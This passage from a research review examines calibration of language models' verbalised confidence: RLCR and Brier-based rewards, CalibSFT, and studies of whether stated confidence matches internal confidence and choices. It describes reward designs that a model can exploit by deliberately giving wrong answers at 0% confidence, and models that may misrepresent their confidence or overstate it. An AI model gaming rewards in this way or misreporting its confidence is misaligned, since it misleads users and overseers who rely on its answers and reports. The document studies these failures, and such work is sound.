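With the ordinary reward, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because the model got more answers right. Its ECE equals its share of wrong answers, both on HotpotQA (0.37) and on the unfamiliar questions (0.46). A model that claimed 100% confidence every time would get the same ECE figures and the same AUROC of 0.50.

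RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues removed that reasoning from the RLCR model, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the reasoning to the ordinarily trained model lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

The RLCR model was still clearly overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%. The reward also compares stated confidence only with the answer key, so it directly trains calibration but not faithfulness.

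### Rewards that encourage deliberate errors

The reward for correctness is essential because the Brier penalty alone can favor answers the model knows are wrong. Under that penalty, a model that honestly states 60% confidence scores −0.24 on average (−0.6 × 0.4² − 0.4 × 0.6²). A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence scores 0, so it does better and is perfectly calibrated, even though its answer is useless.

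Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require that:

- f rises with confidence and g falls with it;
- stating the true probability gives the best expected reward, as with any proper scoring rule;
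- this best expected reward rises with the probability of being right, so that a better answer always pays.

If the first two conditions hold, the third holds exactly when a right answer at confidence close to zero earns at least as much as a wrong one. This is because the best expected reward rises with the probability p at the rate f(p) − g(p), and this gap is smallest at zero confidence. RLCR just meets this condition, because both rewards are 0 there. The Brier penalty alone does not, because a right answer at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. A version of RLCR with the penalty doubled also fails. Its best expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%, so on hard questions a model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns 0.

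Tan and colleagues trained three small models with such rewards. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

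With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell most steeply on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. But the theory describes incentives, and training did not always follow them. The doubled penalty hardly affected accuracy on one set of maths problems and reduced it almost to zero on another. On that second set, one reward that met all the conditions also reduced accuracy on the easy problems from 53% to 33%.

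At a threshold of 50%, Kalai and colleagues want a model to answer "Unknown" to a question it would probably get wrong, and the doubled penalty has the same break-even point. This behavior counts as an exploit only because the developer wanted the model's best guess with an honest number attached. The two approaches are closely related. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the threshold scores over many values of t produces a reward that models can't exploit, if a model counts as answering whenever its stated confidence c exceeds t. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

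### Starting with too few confidence values

Even a sound reward has little effect on confidence values that the model almost never states, because reinforcement learning works by sampling responses and making the better-rewarded ones more likely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found this problem in practice when they sampled maths answers from three open models before any calibration training. Each model mostly stated a few high values, even for wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%.

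During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted between a few commonly used confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. On the full set of maths benchmarks, however, the trained model's AUROC was 0.824, up from 0.719 before training.

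Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own outcome (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average target still matches the 60% success rate, but the model also learns to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, which a model could not learn from Lin and colleagues' labels because they were the same for every question of a given type.

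Wang and colleagues then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model trains on the whole range. It learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE | Unfamiliar: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
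| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination had the best calibration and discrimination on both kinds of task, and CalibSFT also improved four other reinforcement learning methods. Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler supervised stage before RLCR, using uncertainty analyses written by another model. It also improved calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. CalibSFT avoided that loss, but the ECE after both stages was still about twice as high on unfamiliar tasks as on maths.

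## Testing whether stated confidence is honest

A model can be calibrated or honest without being both. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be calibrated by imitating a speaker whose beliefs it does not share. A model that faithfully reports an internal confidence that is too high is honest but miscalibrated.

Lin and colleagues argue that if GPT-3 is well calibrated on diverse questions after fine-tuning, it is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence. This is partly convincing, because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses differed from people's, so copying how people hedge would not have given it calibrated percentages.

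GPT-3's training labels were success rates for whole types of question, so it could have learned to estimate those rates without using its confidence in the particular answer.

A model with accurate internal confidence can also misreport it and still be calibrated. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half its answers and 50% confident in the other half, and is right at those rates. If it states 70% every time, its ECE is 0 even though every statement misreports its confidence. Testing the two halves separately would expose the misreporting, so varied questions help, but only if the evaluator can sort them into the groups that the model distinguishes internally.

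Evaluators can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, with another measure of its internal confidence, and with its choices. A mismatch may come from poor self-knowledge, which means the internal confidence is wrong, or from poor reporting, which means the model does not reliably put that confidence into words. It may also come from misrepresentation, which means the model could report its internal confidence but states another figure, for example because it was rewarded for sounding sure. Each hypothetical model below is right 60% of the time.

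| Hypothetical model | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Matches accuracy? | Matches internal confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor self-knowledge, faithful report | 90% | 90% | No | Yes |
| Poor reporting or misrepresentation | 60% | 90% | No | No |
| Calibrated imitation | 90% | 60% | Yes | No |

A model's choices provide evidence of its confidence that does not depend on what it states. Suppose answering a question is worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct is above 70%. If a model states 90% confidence but declines to answer, it is either choosing badly or less confident than it stated.

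### Stated confidence and accuracy

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That average combines errors in opposite directions. Almost all the models were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. On logic questions from the LSAT, the law school equivalent, several were far too confident:

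| Model | Accuracy on LSAT logic | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.9% | 80.9% |
| GPT-o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 98.0% |

GPT-4o and GPT-o3 stated similar confidence, although one got about a third of the questions right and the other nearly all of them.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty without changing the type of question. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, estimates the age at death, and states how likely the estimate is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

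Psychologists have observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is noisy and varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model that faithfully reported a noisy internal estimate would show the same pattern, so the effect is not evidence of misrepresentation. Hidden difficulty cannot explain the LifeEval result, because the question gives the width of the range.

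Models also state their confidence in each answer on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test gives a root-mean-square calibration error, which counts large gaps between confidence and accuracy more heavily than ECE does. When the test came out in early 2025, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points. In late November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 points.

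The second and third models were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. A model with that accuracy that gave 100% confidence for every answer would have an error of about 54, so the third model was hardly better calibrated than that.

The test exaggerates overconfidence because the organisers considered only questions that several frontier models had failed. Suppose a calibrated model gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. On a test of only those 100 questions, its confidence would be 90% and its accuracy zero. This bias should be weaker for newer models, whose mistakes played no part in the selection. It also can't easily explain a difference as large as 20 against 51 between equally accurate models.

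### Whether reasoning models do better

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were better calibrated on LifeEval. Michael and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six non-reasoning models. Some of the reasoning models seem to have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, which showed almost no such signs, had an ECE of 0.040, compared with 0.085 for GPT-4o, the best calibrated of the non-reasoning models.

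*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary assistants with reasoning models from the same families. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-V3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.354, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.082. R1's accuracy was 20 points higher and its ECE was 27 points lower, so greater accuracy does not account for the whole improvement in calibration.

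Reasoning training made models worse at declining factual questions they could not answer. Across two factual tests, Qwen2.5-32B declined to attempt 2,492 questions, while a version trained on examples of long reasoning declined only 76. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, the larger of the two tests, rose only from 5.3% to 7.3%, so most of the extra answers must have been wrong. DeepSeek-R1 declined 81 questions, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on attempted questions, so it does not directly measure this drop in abstention.

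Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The researchers also varied how much two of the models reasoned. On GPQA, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, it raised accuracy only slightly and raised ECE much more, as the models became more confident in their wrong answers. This is probably because longer reasoning can correct a faulty deduction but rarely recovers a fact the model never learned.

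Mei and colleagues then gave the reasoning to the same model in a new session and asked it to look for flaws before stating a confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the two models that improved, the written reasoning seems to have contained grounds for doubt that the original confidence did not reflect. They were therefore overconfident partly because they did not use information in their own reasoning, though this does not show whether they had represented this doubt internally when they first answered.

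### Stated confidence and internal confidence

Nobody can read a model's internal confidence directly, so researchers use substitutes. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) used agreement among repeated answers. They tested 16 models on ten datasets, without asking them to state their confidence as a number. A separate model split each response into individual claims and rated how decisively the response expressed each one. In "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", for example, the second claim is less decisive than the first. The researchers sampled 20 more responses and measured how many supported each claim.

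The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and agreement. Liu and colleagues average this score across the range of agreement levels, weighting each level equally, so that a model can't score well just because most of its answers are consistent. With no instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5, because its score at each level equals the agreement, which averages 0.5. The models wrote very decisively even when their repeated answers disagreed.

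Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised the scores to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best prompt for each dataset. This is limited evidence of faithfulness, because hedging every claim can also raise the score. A model that worded every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, although its wording would carry no information. Liu and colleagues also found that decisiveness correlated only weakly with agreement for most models.

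Prompts that ask a model to reflect on its own confidence raised faithfulness, the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence, by up to 61%. If changing the instructions can improve this match, part of the original mismatch came from the model reporting its confidence poorly. Faithfulness was also only weakly related to calibration in most models. One prompting method designed to improve calibration reduced GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on a trivia test from 0.57 to 0.21.

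Agreement among a model's repeated answers is an imperfect substitute for its internal confidence. Reinforcement learning can make a model give the same answer repeatedly even when the evidence for it is modest, which would make a suitably hedged response look unfaithful. Agreement also does not measure whether the answer is true, since a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it 20 times and still be faithful in sounding certain.

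In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models how confident they were that an answer to an MMLU question was correct. They presented each of the question's four options in two ways, once as the model's own earlier response and once as part of the user's message.

| How the model gave its confidence | Average rise in confidence when the answer appeared as its own | Average rise in ECE |
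|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The last figure is the source of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' claim that presenting the answer as the user's improves calibration by up to 26%. It is an average, and results varied widely between models. The difference in ECE was 0.436 for Qwen3-30B, but 0.025 and not statistically significant for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with confidence 7.6 to 22.2 points higher for answers presented as its own.

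Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged about 135% to 243% when the options came from the user and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts its own answers because it would have given a different one if it had been unsure. That inference would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers inserted all four options, three of them wrong. The wording of the question also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer". The effect persisted on an open-ended version of MMLU with no options listed, where confidence was 7.5 to 19.6 points higher on average.

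Ignorance of the subject can't explain the gap, because the question and the proposed answer are the same in both versions. If the model has a single level of confidence in the claim, at least one of the two figures must differ from it. The lower figure is closer to the model's accuracy, but that doesn't mean it reflects the model's confidence more faithfully.

### Stated confidence and choices

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing that a decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the stated confidence predicted this choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

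Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was on average 0.16 higher across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

If a model's stated confidence predicts its choices better than it predicts correctness, that alone is not a sign of dishonesty. A perfectly calibrated and faithful model might show every answer in which it is more than 50% confident and withhold the rest. Its confidence would predict perfectly which answers it shows, with an AUROC of 1, but couldn't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers given at 80% confidence would be wrong.

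Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for and tested the remainder. In the four models without reasoning, it still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness at about chance level, with a median of 0.49. Stated confidence thus seems to partly reflect a model's tendency to commit to an answer, separate from evidence that the answer is right. This conclusion depends on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence about correctness. They captured less of it in reasoning models, where stated confidence often predicted correctness better.

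Measurements inside one model, Gemma 4 31B, support the same conclusion. A simple classifier using the model's activations just after it answered, before the choice was presented, predicted what it would choose with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran also altered the activations along a direction associated with low stated confidence but not with low token probability, and the model abstained more often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, after allowing for token probabilities.

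So stated confidence is connected to what models do, but it may not mean what users think it means. A user who reads "80% confident" takes it as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. In the models without reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The models therefore had relevant information that they left out of their reports, so the problem looks more like poor reporting than poor self-knowledge.

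A harder requirement is that a model should become more cautious as the penalty for mistakes increases. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. As in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, each penalty implies a confidence threshold for answering, such as 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

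The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling them to decide whether to abstain based on their confidence made little difference. The table shows results for four of the models on 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Dividing each score by 1 plus the penalty makes scores comparable across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Score from the model's choices | Score if a program applied the threshold |
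|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | 19.2% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76.1% | 11.9% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The last column shows the score each model would have received if a program had abstained for it whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. Wang and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the stated confidence was useful and that the models failed to use it. The evidence for this is weak on these questions, because a model that always abstained would score 0, which is higher than every score in the table. The evidence is stronger on GPQA, where the same procedure raised GPT-5-mini's average score over all penalties from 0.252 to 0.320.

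These results are compatible with Kumaran's. A model can abstain more often on answers it is less sure of, as Kumaran found, and still fail to move its threshold when the penalty changes. Kumaran also had models decide whether to abstain in a separate step, which may make abstaining easier than when a model has to answer and decide in a single response.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal confidence might fit its decisions better than the confidence it states. If so, the models would be understating their confidence, which would also be unfaithful, though the usual problem is overstatement. At a penalty of 100, however, answering would make sense only if the models were at least 99% sure, and most of their answers on Humanity's Last Exam were wrong. A simpler explanation is that training gave the models a habit of answering, which would leave open whether their stated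 confidence was sincere.

The models' stated confidence also stayed almost constant as the penalty rose, but they had no reason to adjust it, since their scores depended only on whether they answered and whether they were right. To detect misrepresentation, an experiment would have to reward a model for stating a particular level of confidence, then check whether its reports moved towards that level while its internal confidence and its choices stayed the same.
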